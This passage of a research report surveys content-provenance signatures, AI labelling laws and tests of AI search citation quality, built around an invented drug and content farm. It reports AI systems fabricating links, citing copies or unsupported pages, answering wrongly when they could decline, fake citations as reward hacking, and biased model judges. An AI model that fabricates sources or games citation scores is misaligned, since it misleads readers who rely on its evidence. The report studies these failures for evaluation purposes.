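| Edits the image in an old program, then signs it in a new one | A valid new record that doesn't list the first edit |
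| Takes a screenshot | No record |

The last two rows matter most in practice, because neither produces an error. C2PA's explainer says that in the fourth case the new signer implicitly vouches for the unrecorded edit. The reader then depends on that signer's judgement.

### Records for text and web pages

Text came late to the standard. C2PA has supported Word files and e-books since 2023, but C2PA's announcement of version 2.3 lists plain text documents among the new file types. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three methods in version 2.4, which came out in April 2026:

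- For plain text, software converts the record into invisible characters and adds them at the end.
- For structured text such as source code, it puts the record, or a link to it, in a comment or a header block.
- For web pages, it puts the record, or a link to it, in the page's head, a part of the code that browsers don't display.

The web page method is the most relevant to citation checks, but it is fragile. The documentation for writerslogic's software library *c2pa-html* explains that the hash covers the exact bytes of the page. The hash no longer matches if a publishing system changes the style of quotation marks in the code or removes extra spaces, or if a content delivery network, which stores copies of pages close to readers, tidies the code. Publishers therefore have to sign a page after every other program has finished changing it.

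Suppose the hospital signs its page on nelvaprin and its delivery network then removes some blank lines. The validator reports the same mismatch it would report if a hacker had changed "four hours" to "two hours". If harmless mismatches are common, readers will learn to ignore every mismatch.

The hash also covers only the page's own code. If a script loads the dosage advice from another file, someone can change that advice without invalidating the record.

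When someone copies a paragraph from a browser, they don't copy a record stored in the page's HTML head. Encypher stores its record as invisible characters at the end of the text. These can survive copying and pasting, but a reader who copies a paragraph from the middle doesn't get them. A reader who copies only the last paragraph does, but the record's hash covers the whole document, so it won't match the paragraph. Software that removes invisible characters also removes the record.

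AI search systems mostly work with extracts. A search tool that passes a few sentences to the model will usually drop anything in the page's HTML head. The system could still use provenance records if it checked each complete page before extracting text and kept the result with the extract.

The evidence that C2PA is used for text is mostly software that publishers could adopt. Encypher, which says it wrote the C2PA text specification, sells text-signing services and offers a free library in four programming languages. The writerslogic library is at version 0.1.0. Image tools adopted C2PA much earlier. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, and Adobe builds the records into its Creative Cloud programs.

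Readers who open a page at its own address already have some of this protection. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to confirm that a page comes from the domain in the address bar and that nobody changed it on the way. If the page is on the hospital's own site, a C2PA record adds little about who published it. The record would help more if another site republished the page, or if it showed how the hospital had used AI.

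### What a valid signature leaves open

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA record as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a record reliably shows that the listed signer signed it and that nobody has tampered with the content or the assertions since. C2PA also says that a record can't show whether the content is accurate.

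*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a legitimate signer can put misleading assertions in a valid record. A file's record and its watermark can also contradict each other. If a page's record attributes the text to a person but a detector finds a model's watermark, the signature doesn't show which is right.

Human authorship is especially hard to establish for text. A camera's sensor can measure the scene in front of it, but a word processor records only the text entered into it, and a person can paste in a chatbot's answer or retype it. The program could accurately record that someone created a new document and typed 600 words, even though a model had composed every sentence.

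A signature may add little in the case of the invented clinic. Its owner could write articles with a model, edit them in a mainstream program and publish them with valid records from that program. The records would be genuine even though the four-hour figure didn't come from a pharmacist. The owner could also skip the signature and paste the Content Credentials logo onto the page. *Media Integrity and Authentication* lists this as a known attack, and it works on anyone who relies on the logo without running a validator.

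A record could help more with judging whether the page is an independent source. If the clinic's software recorded that a model had generated the text, a reader or an AI search system would know not to treat the page as a separate human source. C2PA also allows a record to include the prompt given to the model. But the clinic's owner has no reason to keep such a record and could easily remove it.

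### Missing records and bad signatures

Most missing records were probably lost by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove them. In a paper answering common criticisms, C2PA (2025) acknowledges that platforms may routinely remove or damage records when they resize or compress files. Neither source gives a rate, so it is unclear how often any one platform loses records.

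C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online store. A validator can find it through a watermark in the file or a fingerprint, a code that stays similar when the file changes slightly. Fingerprints can match the wrong file, so C2PA recommends that a person review those matches. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* adds that an attacker may be able to craft content that matches someone else's record. Paraphrasing text would usually remove the watermark too.

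Provenance records can also fail while still attached. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), including a researcher from the US National Security Agency, analysed the C2PA specification and tested several validators. They concluded that C2PA doesn't meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence.

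Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image in 2026, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither validator mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The specification allows this because validators don't have to check for revoked certificates. In version 2.3, a skipped check produces an "informational" code, not a failure. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, since a validator that asks about a certificate online may reveal what its user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators should download lists of revoked certificates instead, which would protect privacy better. C2PA forbids the programs that create records from using such lists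 and says downloading them could take too long.

The researchers found several other problems:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a record without a validator noticing.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location of a photograph outside the part of the file that the hash protects. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
- An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.
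- C2PA's programme for certifying products relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and doesn't examine their source code.

C2PA had replied to earlier critics on some of these points in its September 2025 paper. It defended certificates as a technology in use for more than 30 years, and said its certification programme holds companies to security requirements. It explained that a signer can keep a record valid after the certificate expires by adding a trusted timestamp before then. It also recommends that signers include proof that their certificate hasn't been revoked.

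The reply on expiry is reasonable if publishers remember to add the timestamps. The reply on revocation is weaker, because an attacker with a stolen key won't follow a recommendation. The researchers say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

Cameras with the highest security rating have failed too. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) presented an AI-generated image that a validator accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, and a YouTube video falsely labeled as captured with a camera.

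These attacks matter less for a typical web article. Forging the hospital's signature would require the hospital's key or a flaw in its software, but the owner of a content farm can sign under a plausible name of their own without attacking anything.

### Do marking and labelling laws reach a web article?

EU and Chinese laws cover machine-written text, but California's transparency law doesn't. All three impose duties on AI companies, and some also impose them on publishers or platforms.

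Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. This includes text, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* confirms. Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.

Article 50(4) covers publishers. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so. The duty doesn't apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has been through human review or editorial control.

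The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the transparency duties. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, a later package of changes, the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline for Article 50(2) to 2 December 2026. Both dates have now passed. The code of practice is voluntary, but in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference for showing compliance.

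Under these rules, the invented clinic would probably have to label its articles if it published them for readers in the EU, because drug safety is plausibly a matter of public interest and nobody reviewed the text. The hospital wouldn't need a label, because a pharmacist checked its page and the hospital takes responsibility for it. The exemption therefore depends largely on whether someone is accountable for the text, which is more useful to a reader than a label on everything a model helped write.

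But the clinic's page already lists a false reviewer, and its owner could use that name to claim the exemption. A regulator would have to find the owner to disprove the claim. A reader can therefore learn very little from the lack of a label, because a person may have written the page, someone may have reviewed it, or the owner may have ignored the law.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to images, video and audio. It requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in such content and to offer a free detection tool. Amendments from 2025 also require large platforms, including search engines, to show users the provenance data they find in content, starting in January 2027. The act could therefore cover a generated photograph on the clinic's page, but not the article around it.

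China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and go further for text. AI services must add a visible label to generated text and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that is or may be AI-generated. People who post such content must declare it. An AI service can omit the visible label at a user's request, but it must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the text, and it must keep a log for at least six months.

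As written, the Chinese rules come closest to covering a machine-written article from the model to the reader. But they depend on platforms finding the file's metadata, which is lost when someone copies the text into a web form. They also have little force over sites run outside China.

### Signing sources that people have reason to trust

Marking machine-written text depends on cooperation from the people with the least reason to give it. Trustworthy sources do have a reason to sign their work, since a hospital, for example, wants readers to recognise what it publishes. EBU (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the vera.ai project, describes signing as one of two approaches to disinformation, alongside better tools for checking suspicious content, and recommends using both.

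Public bodies and broadcasters are turning to signed provenance records to show that their content is genuine. The UK government announced a trial in October 2026 to help people recognise genuine government content (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026) reports that broadcasters, including Ukraine's public broadcaster, increasingly treat C2PA as a way to prove that real footage is real. People once expected it to expose fakes, but AI can now produce footage that nobody can tell from the real thing.

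An impostor can make machine-written text look unmarked by stripping its watermark, but can't make a page look like a hospital's signed advice by stripping anything from it. This gives signatures an advantage over watermarks for checking cited pages. An AI search system could also look for the hospital's signature on copies of its advice and count the signed copies as one source.

How much an unsigned page should worry a reader depends on how many honest publishers sign. Suppose responsible publishers have checked 80% of cited pages, nobody has checked the other 20%, and 1% of the unchecked pages carry a signature from a recognised institution.

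| Share of checked pages with a signature | Chance that a signed page is unchecked | Chance that an unsigned page is unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 55% |

The numbers are invented, but other plausible ones would show the same pattern. While few publishers sign, a signature is reassuring, but its absence means almost nothing. An unsigned page becomes suspicious once most publishers sign, though 45% of unsigned pages in the last row still come from publishers who checked their work. Many of these pages would be on small sites, and a search system that avoided unsigned pages would drop them along with the content farms.

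C2PA says it doesn't want a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned content less, but in its explainer it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. The standard is free to use, and C2PA says organisations of any size can adopt it. But publishers who want their own certificate may have to pay, and C2PA says in its FAQ that each certificate authority sets its own fees. A local patients' group would also need someone to make sure its website doesn't break the signatures.

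A hosting company could sign pages for all its customers at little cost to each. The record would then show that the page came from the hosting company's software, and a content farm using the same host would have the same record. Small publishers need a signature with their own name on it, so somebody has to check who they are.

A verified name doesn't show that a publisher is careful. The *Kalamazoo Beacon*, the site that promoted one congressional candidate, could have signed every article under its own name, and readers would still have needed to find out who ran it. Someone has to decide which signers deserve trust, and any list short enough to review properly will leave out many good sources.

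Provenance records could also expose people who publish anonymously. C2PA doesn't require a record to name a person, but software may collect names anyway. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker installs C2PA software because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country. She later records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Data attached to the file could identify her, although she never used AI.

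C2PA's tools for removing information are meant for cases like this, but they protect her only if she knows the record exists and removes the right parts before sending the file. Deleting the whole record would be safer, but her evidence would then be at a disadvantage under a system that favours signed sources.

As a reasonable compromise, AI search systems could treat a signature from a known institution as a point in a page's favour and a missing signature as neutral. That would help a reader with the hospital's page and with copies of it on other sites. It would not help with most questions in a data void, where the only pages may come from unknown publishers.

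## What do tests of citation quality measure, and what do they miss?

Most tests of citation quality measure support, meaning whether the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. AI systems still often fail these tests. But a system could pass all of them while citing only content farms, because a machine-written page can support an answer as well as any other page. Researchers have also tested whether models use the sources they cite, though mostly on small or old models. Few tests measure whether a source is reliable or independent.

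### How support became a score

The usual scores grew out of the test by Rashkin and colleagues, which puts "According to this page" in front of a claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned it into two percentages:

- Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement next to them.

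A system needs both high recall and high precision. If it cited every page on the web after each sentence, its recall would be high but its precision would be very low.

Annotators applied these definitions to four AI search systems from early 2023, using 1,450 questions. They first removed sentences that made no claim, such as "Would you like to learn more?" For each remaining sentence, they judged whether the cited pages together supported all of it. They also labelled each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation giving partial support counted towards precision only if the sentence's citations together supported the whole sentence and no single citation did. For example, if a sentence says that cycling benefits the heart and improves cholesterol, and one cited page supports only the first claim and another only the second, both citations count.

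Liu, Zhang and Liang found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The correlation was −0.96, but it probably compares the averages of only four systems. The researchers suspect that some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less useful.

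In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the scoring in a benchmark called ALCE, replacing annotators with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. By this measure, about half of the answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave to open-ended questions from Reddit were not fully supported by their citations.

ALCE's precision rule can penalise a sensible citation. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that if one page supports a whole sentence and a second page supports only half of it, ALCE counts the second citation as irrelevant. According to *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), later methods have split sentences into single claims or used general-purpose language models as judges.

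### A perfect score for a false answer

Suppose an AI search system answers a question about nelvaprin with four statements and five citations. Four of the citations support three of the statements, and the fifth leads to a page that doesn't support the fourth statement. Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%.

Suppose instead that the system gives four false statements, and after each one cites an article on the invented clinic's site that contains all four. The article supports every statement, so recall is 4/4. Every citation supports its statement, so precision is also 4/4. The false answer scores higher than the first answer on both measures, even if everything in the first answer was true.

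These scores are meant to measure verifiability, not truth. Liu, Zhang and Liang took the term from Wikipedia, which also expects its sources to be reliable, but neither score includes that requirement.

ALCE separately compares answers with reference answers, which would expose the false statements about nelvaprin. That check needs a known answer, so it can't be used for a new question on the live web. ALCE's results also show that better citation scores needn't mean better answers. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% on one set of factual questions. The share of the correct short answers that ChatGPT included hardly changed, going from 40.4% to 40.2%.

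Other kinds of test ask different questions about a citation, and some could catch the clinic's article:

| Question | Typical test | Would it catch the clinic's article? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open the link, or search for the title | No |
| Support | Compare the claim with the page | No |
| Faithfulness | Change the documents the model reads and see whether its answer or citations change | No, if the model took its claims from the article |
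| Reliability | Have experts assess the source, or compare the claims with known answers | Yes, if the experts investigate the clinic or someone knows the answers |
| Independence | Trace the page's claims to their origin | Yes, if they came from the answering model or a source already counted |

### How well do judges agree on support?

It is hard to judge even whether a cited passage supports a sentence. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared people's labels with GPT-4o's on answers from 45 entries to a research competition. People labelled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage as full, partial or no support, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o gave the same label as people in 56% of cases. It chose "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for people. On another set of topics, people saw GPT-4o's label first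 and agreed with it 72% of the time, perhaps partly because it influenced them.

Many disagreements between GPT-4o and human judges were about wording. One answer described Taylor Swift as becoming "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quoted someone who called her "way less naive", but didn't mention better choices. GPT-4o rated the passage as partial support, and the human judge rated it as no support.

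In a follow-up study of the disagreements, another person agreed with GPT-4o more than with the first human judge, although agreement was low with both. Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people. That seems fair for comparing systems, since GPT-4o ranked the entries in much the same order as people did, but it is less reassuring for a reader checking a single link.

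Newer judges still disagree. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claims, two biotechnology students and two language models rated how well the evidence supported each answer. At least three of the four gave the same rating in only 45% of cases. Small differences between systems in an audit may therefore depend on who judged them.

### What recent audits found

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of whether AI search tools could identify the article an excerpt came from, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task should have been easy, because a Google search for each excerpt returned the original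 article among the first three results.

The tools often gave wrong answers when they should have declined. They also made up links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A copied article would pass a support test because it has the same words as the original. The Tow Center could tell the copies from the originals because it had chosen the originals itself.

Automated checks for invented sources can look more accurate than they are. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a checking system agreed with human labels 96% of the time in a first test, but that figure couldn't distinguish it from a checker that called every citation real. In a second test with 73 fabricated citations, the system caught 78.1% of them, and 78.1% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. In a small sample, only 12 of the 20 citations that its first stage passed as real should have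 passed.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a method for checking citations in medical answers. A model splits each answer into statements and checks them against the text of the cited pages. An answer passes only if each statement has support from at least one of those pages. Nearly half of the answers from GPT-4 with web search failed. The share of unsupported statements can be much smaller than the share of failed answers, because one unsupported statement makes the whole answer fail. If an answer has ten statements and each independently has a 95% chance of support, the answer passes only about 60% of the time.

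A correct medical answer can also come with poor evidence. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, models with extra training gave the correct verdict on a claim most often, but models that retrieved documents gave better-supported evidence. Both comparisons used only the cases where the two students agreed.

Research agents do well on the superficial checks and much worse on support. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on questions from a set of 130. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

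| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The researchers call the last column factual accuracy, but their judge compared each claim only with the cited page. The judge would therefore pass a false claim that the page supported and fail a true claim with the wrong link.

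When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing the models to search more, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to keep track of. The scoring may also explain some of the decline. It applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so a report that cited less often could lose points for sentences its links were never meant to cover. Models released since then may do better.

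*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of consumer products, found similar problems. It put 303 questions to nine search and research systems. Among the research modes, the share of citations that supported their statement ranged from 79.1% for GPT-5 to 50.3% for Gemini, though the paper's text gives Gemini 40.3%. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. In its research mode, 58% of citations were accurate, yet 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. These figures are best treated as rough, especially since the model judge's labels correlated at only 0.62 with people's.

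Testing the finished report also doesn't show where a mistake began. Many research systems divide the work among several agents, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples sentences from each agent to find which one introduced an error. This could help developers fix a system, but readers can't use the method because they see only the report.

A few evaluations go beyond support and compare an agent's sources with those that human researchers chose. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes ReportBench, which uses published survey papers as the reference. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) compared a small agent's sources with the papers that a human-written paper had cited. In one setting, the agent's citations supported about 58% of its claims, which would have looked like a success on its own, but the agent had missed many of the papers it was supposed to find. Such a comparison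 would penalise an agent for citing a content farm, but also for citing a good source that the human researchers had overlooked. It works only where experts have already written a reference list.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

A citation is faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and influenced it. Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from this. If someone changes the relevant facts in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material elsewhere, the citation should not change.

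They tested the second prediction on Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, by planting short phrases from its answers in other documents. How often the model cited the altered document depended on where the phrase went:

- 12% when the document was a random one.
- 57% when the document was relevant but the model hadn't cited it.
- 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else.

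The often-quoted 57% therefore measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. It isn't the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan added a control by running the test without the planted words. This mattered most for documents the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these documents somewhere in its new answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. The 79–90% rate with the planted words is therefore not evidence that planting increased citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the matching sentence, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

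They also raise a good objection to their own test. Once a passage contains words from the claim, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this happened. The objection seems weak for the Batman example, though, because the passage still didn't support the claim.

Support and faithfulness tend to go together. ALCE tested a version of ChatGPT that answered from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, so its citations were unfaithful by design. Its citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when it read the passages first, although its answers were nearly as correct. But better matching software could raise the 26.7% without making the citations more faithful.

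### Do model judges favour machine-written evidence?

If the judge in an audit prefers machine-written text, content farms could score higher than they deserve. Evidence on whether judges have this preference is mixed and comes mostly from related tasks.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models two conflicting passages, one written by a model and one retrieved by search. The models tended to follow the generated passage, even when a different model had written it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed a later experiment on whether models favour text by other models. It found that models share a preference for model-written text, but it detected no extra preference for their own. If that holds for models that judge citations, choosing a judge from another company wouldn't remove the bias.

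*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that Gemini models judging search results favoured rankings made by models, but showed no general preference for text that a model had rewritten. The study scored rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting relevant results near the top. On one set of queries, an ideal ordering scored 0.892 by human judgments and one by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ideal ordering fell to 0.864 and Flash's rose to 0.947. A judge can therefore overrate a system that assesses relevance in a similar way, even without any preference for machine-written prose.

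Labels can have the opposite effect. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges preferred answers labelled as human-written to those labelled as a language model's, and preferred answers labelled as an expert's even more. The judges seldom mentioned the label when explaining their choice. A judge with this bias would penalise an honest page that disclosed its use of AI, and might well favour the invented clinic's article, which names a pharmacist as its reviewer.

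Some judges can't open the sources an answer cites. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), answers with more diverse citations had win rates 5.2 to 7.5 points higher with four such model judges. A judge that reads the evidence can still rule carelessly. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra made 27 one-sided rulings in one test, 18 of them just after listing evidence for the other side.

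### When copies count as confirmation

Support tests usually check a statement against its own citations, so they don't detect when several pages share an origin. *DeepTRACE* has two scores for the whole set of sources, but neither solves this. Source necessity measures how many of the listed sources an answer needs to cover its supported statements, so a second source for the same claim counts as unnecessary even if it independently confirms the claim. Citation thoroughness is the share of all possible supporting citations that the answer includes. If three copies of a press release support a statement, citing one scores a third and citing all three scores 100%.

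In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from institutions, such as governments and newspapers, to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models treat copies as extra evidence. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. In some tests, a note explained that all the reports came from one story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted:

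| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Copies with note | Three reworded versions | Reworded versions with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had little evidence besides the reports. Llama and phi4 are small, and the Gemini models are no longer current. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the note is encouraging, but web pages don't carry such notes. Without the note, it accepted every false claim that had three differently worded reports.

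Metales and colleagues used a program that compares wording to match copied articles to their originals. It matched 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the versions produced when three language models each reworded the same 200 articles. A GEO vendor that has a model rephrase one article for ten sites would therefore escape this kind of check.

The researchers also compared the names in two reports, on the theory that an independent reporter will mention people, places or organisations that the first report didn't. This test separated the models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly. However, it identified only 17% of the real news articles that shared a source with an earlier one, so it would miss most of the copying that newspapers already do.

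## How should the testing and training of citing systems change?

Support scores don't penalise citing content farms, so the most promising remedy is to score where the evidence comes from, first in tests and then in training. Researchers have tried this on a small scale, with modest gains. Many of the other proposals have not yet been tried.

| Proposal | Stage |
|---|---|
| Score reliability and independence | Small tests |
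| Count origins instead of links | Small tests |
| Publish the machine-written share of citations | Outside audits exist; regular publication is a suggestion |
| Plant harmless pages as a standing test | One-off experiments; a standing test is a suggestion |
| Weight sources by credibility | Small tests |
| Trace claims to primary records, prefer dated archive copies | Suggestions |
| Warn when only weak sources exist | Seen in one service with a closed archive; a suggestion for web search |
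| Show source ratings in chatbots | On sale |
| Reward source quality in training | One small test |
| Have models debate the sources | Suggestion |
| Rerun code, recompute results, check proofs | In use |

### Scoring more than support

A test by Zhao and colleagues asks up to six questions about an answer and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page that exists?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
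3. Do those pages have at least two separate origins?
4. If the retrieved pages disagree, does the answer acknowledge this?
5. Does the answer describe the agreement or disagreement fairly?
6. If there is a conflict, does the answer give more weight to pages that are authoritative, recent and consistent?

An answer's score is the number of the question it failed, or 7 if it passed them all. Of the 256 Tencent answers described earlier, a third failed the question about separate origins, 12.5% overlooked a conflict, and only a third scored 7.

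The test takes little compute. A small model that the researchers trained as a judge correctly scored 83.9% of their benchmark answers. But it judges how an answer uses the pages provided, not whether the answer is true, so it might well count two invented clinics with separately generated articles as two origins.

Judging whether a source is reliable still requires people. Einarsson and colleagues paid their experts about €10.45 for each answer reviewed, or roughly €5,800 for 551 reviews. But two experts independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times, too few to show how consistent such judgments are. The researchers suggest having a language model check each cited page against explicit criteria, with the experts' flags as a benchmark.

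### A scorecard for one answer

When Zhao and colleagues count origins, they treat two pages as having the same origin if one reposts or paraphrases the other, or if both rely on the same press release or dataset. Separate interviews or experiments count as separate origins, even when they concern the same event. A page that summarises other reports is grouped with those reports.

Suppose an AI search system tells a user to leave four hours between nelvaprin and iron tablets, and cites five pages:

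| Cited page | Supports the claim | Origin of the figure | Confirmed expert review | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Yes | Patient trial | Yes | No flag |
| Second hospital | Yes | Same trial, copied from the first hospital | No | No flag |
| Health website | Yes | Same trial, through the first hospital | No | Flag |
| Medicines regulator | Yes | The regulator's own study | Yes | No flag |
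| Invented clinic | Yes | None found | No | Flag |
| Score | 5 of 5 | 2 origins | 2 of 5 | 2 flags |

A support test would report only the 5 out of 5. If each independent page multiplied the odds by 4.5, as in the earlier example, a reader who counted all five pages as independent would go from 50% to 99.9% sure, but two origins justify about 95%. The scores should stay separate, because perfect support could hide a lack of independent evidence in an average. The detector's result is the least useful for a single answer, since detectors are too often wrong about individual pages.

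Merging can also discard real evidence. If three reporters at one newspaper each phone a different pharmacist, their stories may share some errors, but three calls still provide more evidence than one. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured this loss with artificial yes-or-no problems. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were independent, 1.7 when the correlation between their errors was 0.3, and only one when the reports were exact copies.

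The researchers then told models to count each source once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their estimates went from almost exactly right to off by about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square error). Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent errors, but better with exact copies. A test should therefore merge copies and paraphrases, but not everything from one publisher.

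### Publishing the machine-written share

A test that measures only accuracy can miss a shift towards machine-written sources, as the experiment by Yu and colleagues showed. AI search companies could regularly run a detector on a random sample of the pages their systems cite and publish the share it flags as machine-written.

A sample of 1,000 pages would be large enough. If the detector flagged 16% of them, the sampling error would be only about 2 percentage points either way. The detector's errors matter far more. For the systems and subjects in the studies discussed earlier, they left a plausible range of 14% to 29%. A company should therefore name the detector and its version, give its error rates on recent web pages, and publish the result as a range.

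The main objection is that the share of machine-written sources doesn't measure quality, since a model may have drafted a hospital page that a pharmacist then checked. A company could also lower its figure by dropping every page its chosen detector flags, while still citing machine-written pages the detector misses. An outside auditor with a different detector would make this harder.

### Planting pages on purpose

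Liu and colleagues planted marked articles in the Fudan experiment, and this method could become a standing test. An independent body could post about a new, harmless invention every month and record which systems cite it and whether they warn that the source is weak. In the experiment, the first citations took between 24 hours and more than five days to appear, so each round should last at least a week.

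The posts cost little, but they add false pages to the web, and some systems kept citing the Fudan articles after they were deleted. A planted page also succeeds most easily when its topic is invented. Testers can avoid adding false pages to the web by using a private collection, as *ReliableRAG* (2026) does when it adds one low-credibility document per question. But a private test leaves out the search engine, which might have filtered out the page.

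### Weighting sources by credibility

Developers can use a source's credibility at three stages, according to *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). They can remove weak sources before ranking, rank them lower, or tell the answering model about each source's background.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to change the ranking:

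score = similarity to the question × credibility of the source type

The study assigned credibility scores of 0.95 to peer-reviewed work, 0.90 to government pages, 0.70 to organisations' reports and 0.30 to AI-generated text. Its collection had 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. With these scores, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72% over ten questions. But the misleading documents still took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16, and for two questions they took more places than before.

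The formula also depends on correct labels. Suppose the invented clinic's article has a similarity of 0.9 and the hospital's page 0.8. If the system treats both as organisations' reports, the clinic's article scores higher, at 0.63 to 0.56. If the hospital then discloses that a model drafted its page, the system may relabel the page as AI-generated and cut its score to 0.24. This would penalise the hospital for its honesty, even though a pharmacist had checked the page.

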